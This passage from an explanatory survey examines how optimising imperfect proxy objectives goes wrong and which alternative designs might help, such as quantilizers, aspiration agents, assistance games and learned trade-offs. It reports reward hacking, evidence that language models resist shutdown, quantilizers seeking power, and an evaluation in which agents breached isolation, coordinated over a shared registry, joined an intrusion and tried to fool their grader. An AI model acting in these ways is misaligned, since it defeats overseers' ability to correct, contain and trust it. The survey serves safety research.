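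They prove that if the world settles in some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value there. If one of them were higher, the system could lower it a little without changing the proxy score, then raise the score by spending the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. The world would therefore not yet be in the state with the highest score. This requires only that the system give the missing attribute no value, not that it be hostile to it.

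Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation service. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100. Suppose that no attribute can go below zero, and that the service starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. If the system raises revenue and engagement together and takes resources equally from the other two, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version, true utility also ended up below its starting level, whichever pair of attributes the proxy included.

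The proof relies on assumptions that do not always hold. One is that more of an included attribute always raises the proxy score, but a system that schedules operating rooms, as in section 2, may reach a timetable with no clashes and have nothing further to gain. Another is that lowering any attribute frees resources for the rest. A hospital's proxy might count only the patients it treats and leave out staff health. But exhausted doctors treat fewer patients, so a system that maximised the count would have a reason to protect staff health up to a point.

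### When an omission does harm

An attribute missing from the proxy can fall to its minimum without making the world worse overall. Whether the world gets worse depends on where it starts, as Neth's example from section 1 shows. The goods are happiness x and beauty y, true value is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither good can go below zero. Suppose the proxy is happiness alone and the world starts with 3 of each. The table shows some of the states the system could pass through.

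| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the system uses spare resources, so happiness rises while beauty stays the same. Once these run out, every gain in happiness reduces beauty, and each point of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before. The last point adds only 0.08. The best state has about 3.32 of each and is worth 6.64, so maximising the proxy loses 2.39, or 36% of the available value. The final state is 1.75 worse than the starting point. If the world had started with 2 of each, worth 4, the same final state would have been an improvement of 0.25.

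Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use compactness as a general condition under which a proxy does harm. Compactness means that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is infeasible or worse than that level. This tends to be true when each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before, or takes more resources to produce. Under this condition, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, as long as a missing attribute can fall far enough. If beauty could fall to −10 in Neth's example, the system would lower it that far to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and true value would end at about −5.7.

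Neth argues that compactness is too weak because it does not guarantee harm when the missing attributes cannot fall very low. The example satisfies compactness, yet a world that starts with 2 of each attribute ends up better off. Neth also argues that compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though proxies can fail for those functions too. Suppose an S-shaped function converts every value of x + y into a number between 0 and 1. The ranking of outcomes stays the same and the proxy leads to the same final state, but compactness no longer holds.

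Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one missing feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some missing feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Maximising the proxy cannot lead to the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and it eventually leaves the world worse off than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds. Both conditions hold when the world starts with 3 of each good, because the best state without beauty is worth only 4.25. When it starts with 2 of each, only Minimal Balance holds. Neither holds in a case Neth describes, where true value is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y alone. The best state there has 5 of y and none of x, so leaving x out of the proxy loses no value.

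Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion it supports. If every state with a feature at its minimum is worse than the present, then maximisation that takes the feature to its minimum does harm. The condition is still useful because people can judge whether it holds without knowing the whole true objective. A hospital's managers may not know exactly how much patients' privacy is worth, but they may be sure that no number of extra treatments would make up for patients having no privacy. They could not use the condition to predict how soon the harm would come, because Neth's results concern only where the process ends.

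These results underlie Neth's dilemma from section 1, between broad objectives, which nobody can write down in full, and narrow ones, which eventually do harm. The better choice depends on how much value we would lose with each. In the example, it would be worth giving up as much as 2.39 units of value to find and use the true objective. If finding it meant giving up 3 units, happiness alone would be the better objective, despite its flaws. Neth thinks the problem is more serious for AI than for people, because developers optimise AI systems heavily and may use a single system across the whole planet.

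### Proxies that are right almost everywhere

A proxy can also be wrong without leaving anything out. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether a dangerous agent could pass a test of similarity to human values. In their scenario, researchers train an agent until its scores pass the test, then release it to optimise the world.

Their definition of an optimiser covers many methods. An optimiser starts with a probability for each state of the world and changes those probabilities according to each state's score and the optimising power, k. When k is zero, the probabilities stay the same. As k grows, the expected score never falls, and nearly all the probability eventually moves to states whose scores are close to the maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × score)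 and then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

A proxy is catastrophic if every optimiser that uses it, from every starting point, reduces expected human value to its lowest possible level as k grows without limit. It is η-catastrophic if expected human value always ends at or below some η less than the best available value.

Cross and colleagues describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People value both trains going straight at 0.9, one of them turning at 0.7 or 0.4, and both turning at 0, because they would crash. The agent's scores are the same except that it gives the crash a 1. The table shows what a Boltzmann optimiser would do if all four settings were equally likely at the start.

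| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value | Expected human value with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

More power helps when the scores are correct but does harm when one of them is badly wrong. Cross and colleagues prove that if the number of states is finite and people consider none of them perfect, one wrong score is enough to make a proxy catastrophic. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so an agent could be right about 99.9999% of them and still choose the one that causes a crash. If people do consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all of those and at least one more, so people who would be happy with many different outcomes are safer.

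Their Theorem 5.1 concerns worlds that vary continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Human values and the proxy are both continuous scores from 0 to 1. The researchers test the proxy on randomly chosen states and accept it if its chance of being wrong by more than α is less than β. For any α and β above zero, however small, some catastrophic proxy would pass.

We can build such a proxy by starting with the true score and adding a narrow spike at a state where that score is 0, so that the proxy gives the state a 1. We then lower the highest scores elsewhere very slightly, so that the spike is the only peak, and add a narrow dip at another state so that the proxy still reaches 0. If the spike and the dip are narrow enough, random tests will hardly ever land on them. For example, if together they take up a thousandth of the possible states, 100 random tests have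 a 90% chance of missing both. The spike is also easy to miss when the world has many dimensions, because a region that covers a tenth of the range in each of 20 dimensions takes up only one part in 10²⁰ of the whole.

Testers who knew the worst state could check it directly and rule out any proxy that peaks there, but a proxy could still peak at a nearby state that is almost as bad. The theorem shows that passing a random test cannot guarantee safety, but not that a typical proxy that passes would be dangerous.

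### The right features with the wrong exchange rates

Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that include every attribute people care about and always reward more of each. Such a proxy can be wrong only in the rate at which it trades one attribute for another. Suppose true value is 2a + b and the proxy is a + 2b, where a and b are the amounts of two attributes and neither can be negative. The value lost by maximising the proxy depends on which combinations of a and b are possible.

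| Possible combinations | Best by true value | Chosen by the proxy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b ≤ 1 | a = 1, b = 0, worth 2 | a = 0, b = 1, worth 1 | 50% |
| a² + b² ≤ 1 | a = 0.89, b = 0.45, worth 2.24 | a = 0.45, b = 0.89, worth 1.79 | 20% |
| a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1 | a = 1, b = 1, worth 3 | a = 1, b = 1, worth 3 | 0% |

On the straight frontier in the top row, maximising either objective puts everything into one attribute, and maximising the proxy puts it all into the wrong one. On the curved frontier, each further gain in one attribute means giving up more of the other, so maximising either objective produces a mixture. In the bottom row, the attributes do not compete, so maximising any objective that rewards both leads to the same point.

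The proxy's error is large, because it gives b four times its true weight relative to a. Smaller errors do much less damage. A proxy of 2a + 1.2b would lose nothing on the straight frontier and about 0.3% on the curved one. On the straight frontier, there is no loss while the proxy gives b less weight than a, but the loss jumps to 50% once b has more weight.

In Neth's similar example, leaving beauty out of the proxy loses 36% of the available value. Giving beauty a tenth of its proper weight loses 24%, and giving it half its proper weight loses less than 3%. So when each good has diminishing returns, even an inaccurate weight can be much better than none.

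Theorem 6.1 shows that, if the possible combinations are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has a true value of η or less. Maximising a proxy that rewards every attribute always leads to the frontier (section 1), but with the wrong exchange rates it can lead to any point there, including the worst. On the curved frontier above, the worst point is a = 0, b = 1, which has a true value of 1, 55% less than the best point. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that wants to serve many meals and satisfy its customers. Maximising a proxy that rewards both aims could still mean serving the largest possible number of meals, all of them terrible.

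The theorem is fairly reassuring for the hospital. If equal weights are correct, plans A, B and C on the frontier are worth 11, 13 and 12. As long as a proxy rewards both usefulness and safety, maximising it leads at worst to A, which is worth 2 points less than B, however wrong the proxy's exchange rates are. It never leads to D, the worst plan of all. In general, maximising a proxy that includes every attribute can be fully catastrophic only if the worst possible outcome is on the frontier. Cross and colleagues accept that this can happen but describe it as "not terribly natural".

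A powerful AI might have far more options than the hospital, including some that give up nearly all of one good for a little more of another. Its frontier could then extend to much worse outcomes. This supports a limited version of the fear that values are fragile. Wrong exchange rates that may be harmless when a system chooses among four moderate plans can do serious damage when it can remake an economy.

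### How close a proxy has to be

Maximising a proxy is safe if the proxy is close to the truth everywhere. Let u be the true utility and p the proxy, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. Let b be the best feasible outcome and r the one that maximises the proxy. Then:

u(r) ≥ p(r) − ε ≥ p(b) − ε ≥ u(b) − 2ε

The middle step holds because r has the highest proxy score. The other two steps each allow for an error of up to ε, one at r and one at b. The loss is therefore at most 2ε, however powerful the system is. For example, if the proxy total for each hospital plan is off by at most 0.4, B scores at least 12.6 and C at most 12.4, so the hospital still gets the best plan.

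This is consistent with Cross and colleagues, because their catastrophic proxies are close to the truth for most outcomes but very far from it for a few. At the railway junction, the error in the crash's score is 1, the largest possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. In Yudkowsky's example from section 1, the missing bytes are a small part of the description, but leaving them out might destroy all the value. An objective can therefore be "slightly wrong", in that it scores few outcomes incorrectly or leaves out only a short part of the description, and still be very wrong about the value of some outcomes.

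The bound is difficult to use because nobody knows how to check a proxy on every possible outcome. Developers can compare the proxy with people's judgements on familiar outcomes, where it may be very accurate, but a powerful system may find outcomes unlike any those people considered. The bound still shows what kind of error matters. Small inaccuracies do not add up to a disaster as a system becomes more powerful, but a single large error in an outcome that only a powerful system can reach might cause one.

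### Proxies that nobody could exploit

Another approach is to look for a proxy for which raising the expected score can never lower the expected true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call such a proxy unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They consider the set of all stochastic policies, which are rules for an agent's behaviour that give the probability of each action. Over this set, they prove that a proxy can be unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant, apart from the trivial case in which both rank every policy the same way.

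The hospital's plans show why this is so hard to achieve. Suppose equal weights are correct, so that plans B, C and A are worth 13, 12 and 11, and a proxy scores them 10, 9 and 1. The proxy ranks the three plans correctly. But using B on 60% of days and A on the rest gives an average true value of 12.2 and an average proxy score of 6.4, while using C every day gives 12 and 9. Switching from the mixture to C therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. If mixtures are not allowed, the proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable pairs always exist for finite sets of policies.

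Despite this result, maximising a proxy can still lead to a good outcome. In the example, the proxy gives its highest score to B, which is the best plan, so maximising it fully loses nothing. Under the definition, a proxy fails if it reverses the order of any two policies, even two that no maximiser would choose. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes how strict this is and includes a narrower guarantee, which compares only the policy that maximises a learned reward with a reference policy. That comparison may be enough for developers who want to know whether training has made a system worse.

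### Whether training produces bad proxies

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They say the proxy they built for Theorem 5.1 is not very natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, so a score with one tiny spike at the worst possible state would be an odd thing to learn.

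They could not estimate the risk from this, because calculating a probability requires an assumption about which functions training tends to produce. If simpler functions are more likely, the answer depends on the language used to measure simplicity, and a suitable choice of language can make the probability of a given function as high or low as one likes.

Full maximisation is also a worry when training does not produce a neat spike. A learned score may contain many scattered errors, some too high and some too low. A system that searches for the highest score will tend to find places where the score is too high, and the more states it searches, the larger the errors it can find. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes other researchers' analysis of a model in which an agent chooses from a very large set of outcomes and the result is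 catastrophic with high probability. This analysis answers the objection that bad proxies have only been shown to exist, but only for systems that resemble the model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this on a smaller scale in language models. They used one reward model, a program that scores answers, as a "gold standard" in place of human judges. They then trained other reward models to imitate it and optimised language models to score well on the imitations. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the imitation's score overstated the improvement. Larger language models gained less from this optimisation, but the gap between the two scores was about the same, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

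Aouad and colleagues measured how the amount of feedback affects this peak. Their gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to compare pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they had a language model write 8,192 answers and used the proxy to pick the best from groups of different sizes. Picking from a larger group optimises harder against the proxy.

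They also proved a limit on how much true reward can improve, in a simplified model where the true rewards of different answers follow a bell curve:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true rewards, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. K limits how far the system's choice of answers can move from its original behaviour. The comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so even a perfect learner can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the prompt. The best answer in a large group improves slowly as the group grows. With a bell curve, the best of 100 random draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9.

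In the experiments, the peak in true reward grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the comparisons had no added noise, and it fitted only slightly worse when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse about a third of them. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M without the square root fitted almost exactly as well, so the precise shape of the curve remains uncertain. Under both formulas, the gains slow down sharply. If the improvement were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, using 500 times as much feedback, 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, would make the improvement about 40% larger.

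Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of feedback. A smaller K would waste some of the feedback, and a larger one would risk optimising the proxy's errors. Their experiments do not test the catastrophes in Cross and colleagues' theorems, since a system that picks from 8,192 ordinary answers has few ways to do something disastrous. Aouad and colleagues also located each peak by checking the gold-standard model. Developers trying to satisfy real people have no such model, so they could pass the peak while the proxy's score was still rising.

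## Designs that do not maximise a single fixed objective

Developers who cannot rule out a large error in an objective do not have to build a system that maximises it. Some designs limit how hard the system optimises, so the objective does not have to be safe to maximise. Others let people correct the objective over time, or keep the aims separate and settle conflicts between them without a single objective. Each of these designs also involves a trade-off.

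### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed quantilizers for cases where an objective leaves out something its users care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted range of actions, each with a probability. For the hospital, this could be all the plans that its staff might write, weighted by how likely they are to write each one. The quantilizer scores the plans with a proxy, keeps the highest-scoring fraction q of the range, and picks from that fraction at random. If there are 1,000 equally likely plans and q is 1%, it picks one of the top ten. When q is 100%, it imitates the staff. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that can choose only from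 the trusted range.

Let P(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted range, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions in the best fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and all the others drop to zero, so Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that an action does, and harm is never negative, then:

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a) × h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted range. If a plan from the staff has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, then with a q of 1% the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000. It gets that high only if every disastrous plan is among the best-scoring 1%.

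The bound holds no matter how wrong the proxy is, and it does not require anyone to know which plans are dangerous. A maximiser offers no such protection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple.

The table shows what happens as q falls, if the proxy scores of the staff's plans follow a bell curve.

| q | Average score, in standard deviations above the staff's average | Highest possible risk of disaster |
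|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |

The choice of q therefore trades safety against capability. Each tenfold cut in q raises the upper limit on risk tenfold, but the score improves by less each time. *Embedded Agency* warns that someone adjusting this kind of parameter will see performance improve while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Even if each trial carried a one in 1,000 risk of disaster, a developer who ran 100 trials would have about a 90% chance of seeing none.

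*Embedded Agency* also raises the questions of where a trusted range would come from and how to estimate its risk. If 1% of the staff's own plans were disastrous, a q of 1% would guarantee nothing. The range limits usefulness too, because if the staff would come up with a brilliant plan only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer is very unlikely to pick it unless q is so small that the bound is worthless.

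Plans with several steps can break the bound. If the AI picks from the best 1% of actions at each of three steps, some sequences can become 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely as they were among the staff, so a one-in-a-million disaster could become certain. Quantilizing over complete plans would restore the bound, but SatisfIA, a research project on AI that does not maximise, points out that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. Searching a large share of them soon becomes impractical.

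Quantilizers can also seek power if ordinary plans involve seeking it. Suppose 5% of the staff's plans involve taking over extra computers, and all of those plans score higher on the proxy than the rest. With a q of 5%, the quantilizer will always choose one of them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilization among other decision rules, so picking at random from the better options is not enough to remove this concern. *Embedded Agency* also raises doubts about whether quantilizers "tile", meaning that a quantilizer asked to build a successor would build another quantilizer.

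### Aiming for a target

SatisfIA studies agents that aim for a target, which it calls an aspiration, instead of a maximum. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a chosen number. This is stricter than asking for at least that number, since an agent that only had to reach a minimum could still maximise.

In SatisfIA's example, an agent goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there two times in three. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. It can also stay at home and get none.

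Suppose the target is an average of three apples. The agent could walk to the market and buy one pack, which gives exactly three every time. It could also take public transport, which gets it there only two-thirds of the time. Buying one pack (three apples) or two (six) on those trips would then give an overall average of between two and four. Three is halfway along that range, so on reaching the market the agent would aim for 4.5 apples, halfway between three and six, by buying one pack half the time and two packs the other half. This plan also meets the original target, since two-thirds of 4.5 is three, but the agent comes home with nothing on a third of its trips.

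SatisfIA's general method works in the same way. At each step, the agent considers one action suited to a target no higher than the current one and another suited to a target no lower. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities set so that the average matches the current target. After seeing the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the range it can now reach. SatisfIA proves that if the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly, it can meet any target between the lowest and highest averages it could achieve.

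A cruder method would meet the same target by randomising between the plan with the lowest average result and the plan with the highest. SatisfIA warns that an AI told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level might then choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. The agent therefore needs a way to prefer moderate actions.

Many plans usually meet a target, while few achieve a maximum, so an agent with a target has more plans to choose from. SatisfIA aims to use this choice to favour plans that are safer by general standards, such as those that change the environment less, involve less novel behaviour, or give the agent less capacity to alter the world drastically. An agent that preferred predictable results would walk to the market. A target can also remove a reason to seize resources. The scheduling AI in section 2 could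 improve its chance of success by seizing spare computers, but if its target were a 99.9% chance, doing so would make it overshoot.

The design does worse whenever more really is better, because an agent with a target of three apples will aim for three even if it could bring home six. People also have to choose the target, and if they set it far too high, even an agent that tries to hit it exactly could do great damage. The general safety standards can also conflict. The plan that changes the environment least may be the most novel, so developers would need to rank or weight the standards.

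SatisfIA also assumes that engineers write the decision method by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world. This rules out a single large neural network that learns how to decide during training. Developers of language models would have to give up much of the approach that made those models so capable, or at least rebuild their systems in separate parts. The proof also depends on accurate predictions, which no agent can count on in the real world.

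### Stopping when things get worse

Neth proposes "chill optimization", in which people let an AI maximise the best proxy they have, stop it when true value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it exactly.

In section 8's example of happiness and beauty, stopping at the peak would leave true value 0.06 below the best possible, instead of 2.39. But if people noticed the decline only when happiness had reached 4.17, the world would already be worse off than at the start.

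Neth compares this with a more ambitious strategy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the proxy changes as the world does. At each stage, the proxy includes only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, which is how much true value changes when the system puts slightly more resources into a feature. The system therefore moves resources from the feature where they add the least value to the one where they add the most. In the example, it would shift resources from happiness to beauty once happiness took more resources to increase, until both reached 3.32. Under the compactness condition from section 8, this process leads to the best state. However, people would have to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and if they could do that, they would have little need for a proxy.

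Stopping early requires less information, but it does not guarantee any improvement, because true value might fall from the start. The harm from a proxy can also take a long time to appear. Even when people see that things are getting worse, they may not know why. Neth points out that the AI could be helping while a natural disaster or an adversary makes things worse overall, in which case stopping the AI would be a mistake.

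The strategy works better against gradual decline than against sudden disaster. A hospital could notice that its staff were becoming exhausted and change course, but at section 8's railway junction there would be no sign of trouble before the crash.

Stopping early also works only if the AI lets people switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks that getting an AI to accept shutdown is arguably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation. If he is right, stopping early leaves developers with a somewhat easier problem, but the AI performs less well.

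### Limits on scope and on actions

An AI can also maximise something narrow. A chess program considers only legal moves, so it never tries to hack its opponent's computer, and it still plays far better than any human. A coding agent's objective could likewise include only the quality of the code it delivers, with no value assigned to having more computers afterwards. Such an agent can maximise its objective as fully as possible within those limits.

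Developers could also give the AI preferences about its own actions, like the trading program in section 5 that refuses illegal trades. They could build such a program by first training an unrestricted trader, then training a second program to copy the first one's legal trades and make no trade when the first would make an illegal one.

As a rough upper estimate, the method therefore takes two training runs instead of one, an alignment tax of about 100% on training. That is expensive for a large model but not prohibitive. The estimate leaves out the work of judging which actions are acceptable, which can be slow. For example, a trading firm learns its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The method also requires developers to build the unrestricted system first, which could be dangerous if that system were much more capable than the people supervising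 it.

A training method called MONA removes the agent's incentive to spend several steps setting up a way to cheat, because it never rewards a step for later results. The agent receives a reward for its current step, plus a score from an overseer who judges whether the step looks sensible. But the agent may miss a good long-term plan if the overseer cannot see its value.

Customers have their own reasons to want these limits. A company will not want to lose its files to an agent that malfunctions, and an agent at roughly human level can do good work with little freedom beyond its task. Demand for these limits will probably weaken as AI systems become more capable, because people will want to give them broader tasks.

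The scope of an agent with general access to computers is much harder to limit than that of a chess program. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a summer 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI put about 1,200 agents in isolated computing environments and gave each a cybersecurity task. The agents discovered that they could all reach one internal software registry and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that many AI developers use.

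An independent investigation found that much of the activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded the agents. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on one task, but it relied on the computing environment to enforce this limit, and the environment had a gap. An agent that valued staying within its task might not have used the gap, but developers would need to know that training had given it that preference.

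### Objectives that people can correct

An AI could also treat its objective as unknown. In an assistance game, an AI tries to help a person whose utility function is hidden from it, and learns about that function from what the person does. Researchers have used this idea to explain why an AI might let people switch it off.

Suppose the hospital's AI wants to change a medication schedule. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the change is worth 10 to the hospital and a 40% chance that it does 12 points of harm. Making the change has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If a doctor who knows the truth can veto the change, asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the harmful case never happens. More generally, if U is the unknown value of an action:

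average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

The left side is the value of asking an overseer who allows only good actions. The right side is the value of the AI's better option without asking, either acting or switching itself off. An AI that is unsure of its objective therefore has a reason to accept correction, at least when asking has no downside and the overseer knows which actions are good.

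The AI has less reason to ask if the doctor makes mistakes or the AI becomes more confident. In the example, the AI does better by asking as long as the doctor is wrong less than 44% of the time. If the AI were 95% sure that the change was good, asking would be better only if the doctor were wrong less than 6% of the time. Greater confidence could save doctors a great deal of work if it were justified, but an AI that was confident and mistaken would stop asking when people most needed to correct it.

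Assistance games do not require people to state the objective in advance, but they still assume that one exists. Spizzirri points out that an AI in an assistance game is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one at all. If the value of safety has no exact exchange rate, as section 6 suggested may be true, the AI will be trying to estimate a number that does not exist. Spizzirri still considers assistance games a real improvement over maximising a fixed target.

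Spizzirri goes further and calls for AI whose values always remain open to revision. He argues that any specification of values becomes a trap at "closure", when it stops responding to the process it governs. One reason is that an AI can change the meaning of the words in its own instructions. Suppose developers train an AI to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. If it later becomes able to give clear explanations that do not match how it reached its answers, "transparent" could mean either that its explanations are clear or that they are accurate. The original instruction does not distinguish the two because nobody had needed to.

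He separates four ways in which a system can be closed:

- Its parameters stop changing after training.
- The reward or other objective that guides it is fixed.
- People stop checking and correcting it in any serious way.
- It can no longer revise the concepts it uses to interpret values.

Spizzirri counts a system as closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed, even if its parameters keep changing. A model retrained every month is still closed, because it pursues a fixed target between updates. He wants an AI to interact continually with people who respond to it morally, to experience real consequences of its actions, and to take part in moral discussions as they change. But he accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a narrow tool that people monitor.

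Spizzirri acknowledges that an AI with open values has its own risks. Its values could drift away from human ones, or someone could manipulate the process that forms them. Checking that the process works is at least as hard as checking a fixed specification. The rules for monitoring the AI could also become fixed, which would bring back the problem the design was supposed to solve.

Spizzirri thinks these risks are easier to manage because people can watch values develop, as psychologists observe children's moral development and intervene when it goes wrong. The comparison is not very reassuring, because children develop slowly and resemble the adults who raise them. A company can copy an AI thousands of times, and the AI may learn to influence the people who correct it. Testing is also less informative when values remain open to change, since a system that passes a test today may have different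 values next year. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build such a system.

Because fixed and open objectives both have drawbacks, one compromise is to let people revise the objective, but only through a procedure that is hard to abuse. The hospital might let a committee change the exchange rate between usefulness and safety each year, after a public review. Mistakes would take longer to correct than if the AI learned from every conversation, but a single angry patient or dishonest manager could not change its values.

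### Separate aims and learned trade-offs

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate score for each aim. A common method is to train a system for each of many sets of weights on the aims and let people choose from the resulting Pareto frontier. Engineers do not have to settle on one set of weights in advance, but they have to train more systems, and people still have to choose a trade-off, as section 6 discussed.

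Brennan and colleagues study whether an AI could learn how to make these choices from how people respond to it. In their model, an agent has two aims, completing a task and following a rule of conduct, and it must choose between them in each situation. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a document that someone has requested urgently or withhold it because it contains sensitive information.

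Many copies of the agent face the same situation at once. In each round, people reward one of the two actions. Each copy that took that action produces a fixed number of new copies, and the copies that took the other action disappear. This is a simplified picture of how developers keep the versions of a model that do well and drop the others.

Suppose people reward the task in 80% of rounds and the rule in 20%. A single copy does best by always choosing the task, which succeeds 80% of the time. But if every copy did that, they would all disappear the first time people rewarded the rule. If a share f of the copies chooses the task, m is the number of new copies that each successful one produces, and p is how often people reward the task, the average growth rate is:

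log m + p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

This is highest when p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which means f = p. The group therefore grows fastest when 80% of the copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time. After 100 rounds, 80 of which rewarded the task, a group that sent 90% of its copies to the task would be only about 1% as large as one that sent 80%.

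The result depends on all the copies facing the same uncertainty. If each copy had a different customer, and the customers' judgements were independent, always choosing the task would be best. The model also leaves out the option of asking for clarification, which might be better than either action.

Brennan and colleagues use the model to compare fixed weights with learned ones. With fixed weights, the chance of choosing the task depends on the stakes, meaning how much each action matters for its aim. They chose the best possible weights for a simulated world with 144 situations, in 60 of which people never rewarded the task. In one group of those 60, where the rule had stakes of 2.5, an agent with these weights would break the rule about 0.5% of the time when the task had stakes of 1 and 29% of the time when it had stakes of 3. If the task had stakes of 5, which is beyond the range in the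 simulation, the agent would break the rule 97% of the time. A valuable enough task will outweigh any rule with a fixed, finite weight.

An agent that learned from experience avoided this problem by counting how often people had rewarded the task in each situation and choosing the task at about that rate. After 20,000 rounds, it broke the rule about 0.7% of the time in the same group of situations, whatever the value of the task. Averaged over all 144 situations, it lost about a fifteenth as much growth as an agent with fixed weights. It did better than fixed weights only after about nine encounters with each situation, so it would have made more mistakes at first.

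The learning agent did better because it adjusted to each situation, whereas the other agent used the same two weights everywhere. This does not show that keeping the aims separate is better than using a single score. Brennan and colleagues point out that the learning agent could calculate one score for each action from its counts and behave identically.

A drawback of learning is that later experience can undo it. Suppose an agent has met a situation many times, and people have always rewarded it for following the rule. Developers then train it further in a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. The table shows how many more encounters it takes before at least half of the agent's copies would break the rule, and how many before checking one copy per encounter would probably have caught a violation.

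| Earlier encounters with people | Encounters until half the copies would break the rule | Encounters until a violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

A hundred times as much experience with people makes the agent's behaviour a hundred times as hard to reverse, but delays the first violation by a factor of less than ten. These figures assume that the agent remembers everything. If its estimate instead moved a tenth of the way towards each new result, half the copies would break the rule within seven encounters, however long they had followed it before. Such an agent could adapt more easily to changing values, so memory creates a trade-off between keeping good behaviour and adapting.

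Small neural networks showed a similar pattern. One network, which learned to predict what people would reward and kept training on all its past experience, broke rules 12% of the time after 21 encounters with each situation in the test environment. Networks trained the same way but only on their newest experience broke them more than 97% of the time after three or four encounters. Brennan and colleagues have proposed a similar experiment on language models but do not claim it would give the same result.

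Even an agent that learned perfectly would only match what people reward. If people reward flattery or cannot see a harm, the agent will learn to flatter them or cause that harm. The method removes the need to state an exchange rate, but the rate people reveal through their rewards may still be wrong.

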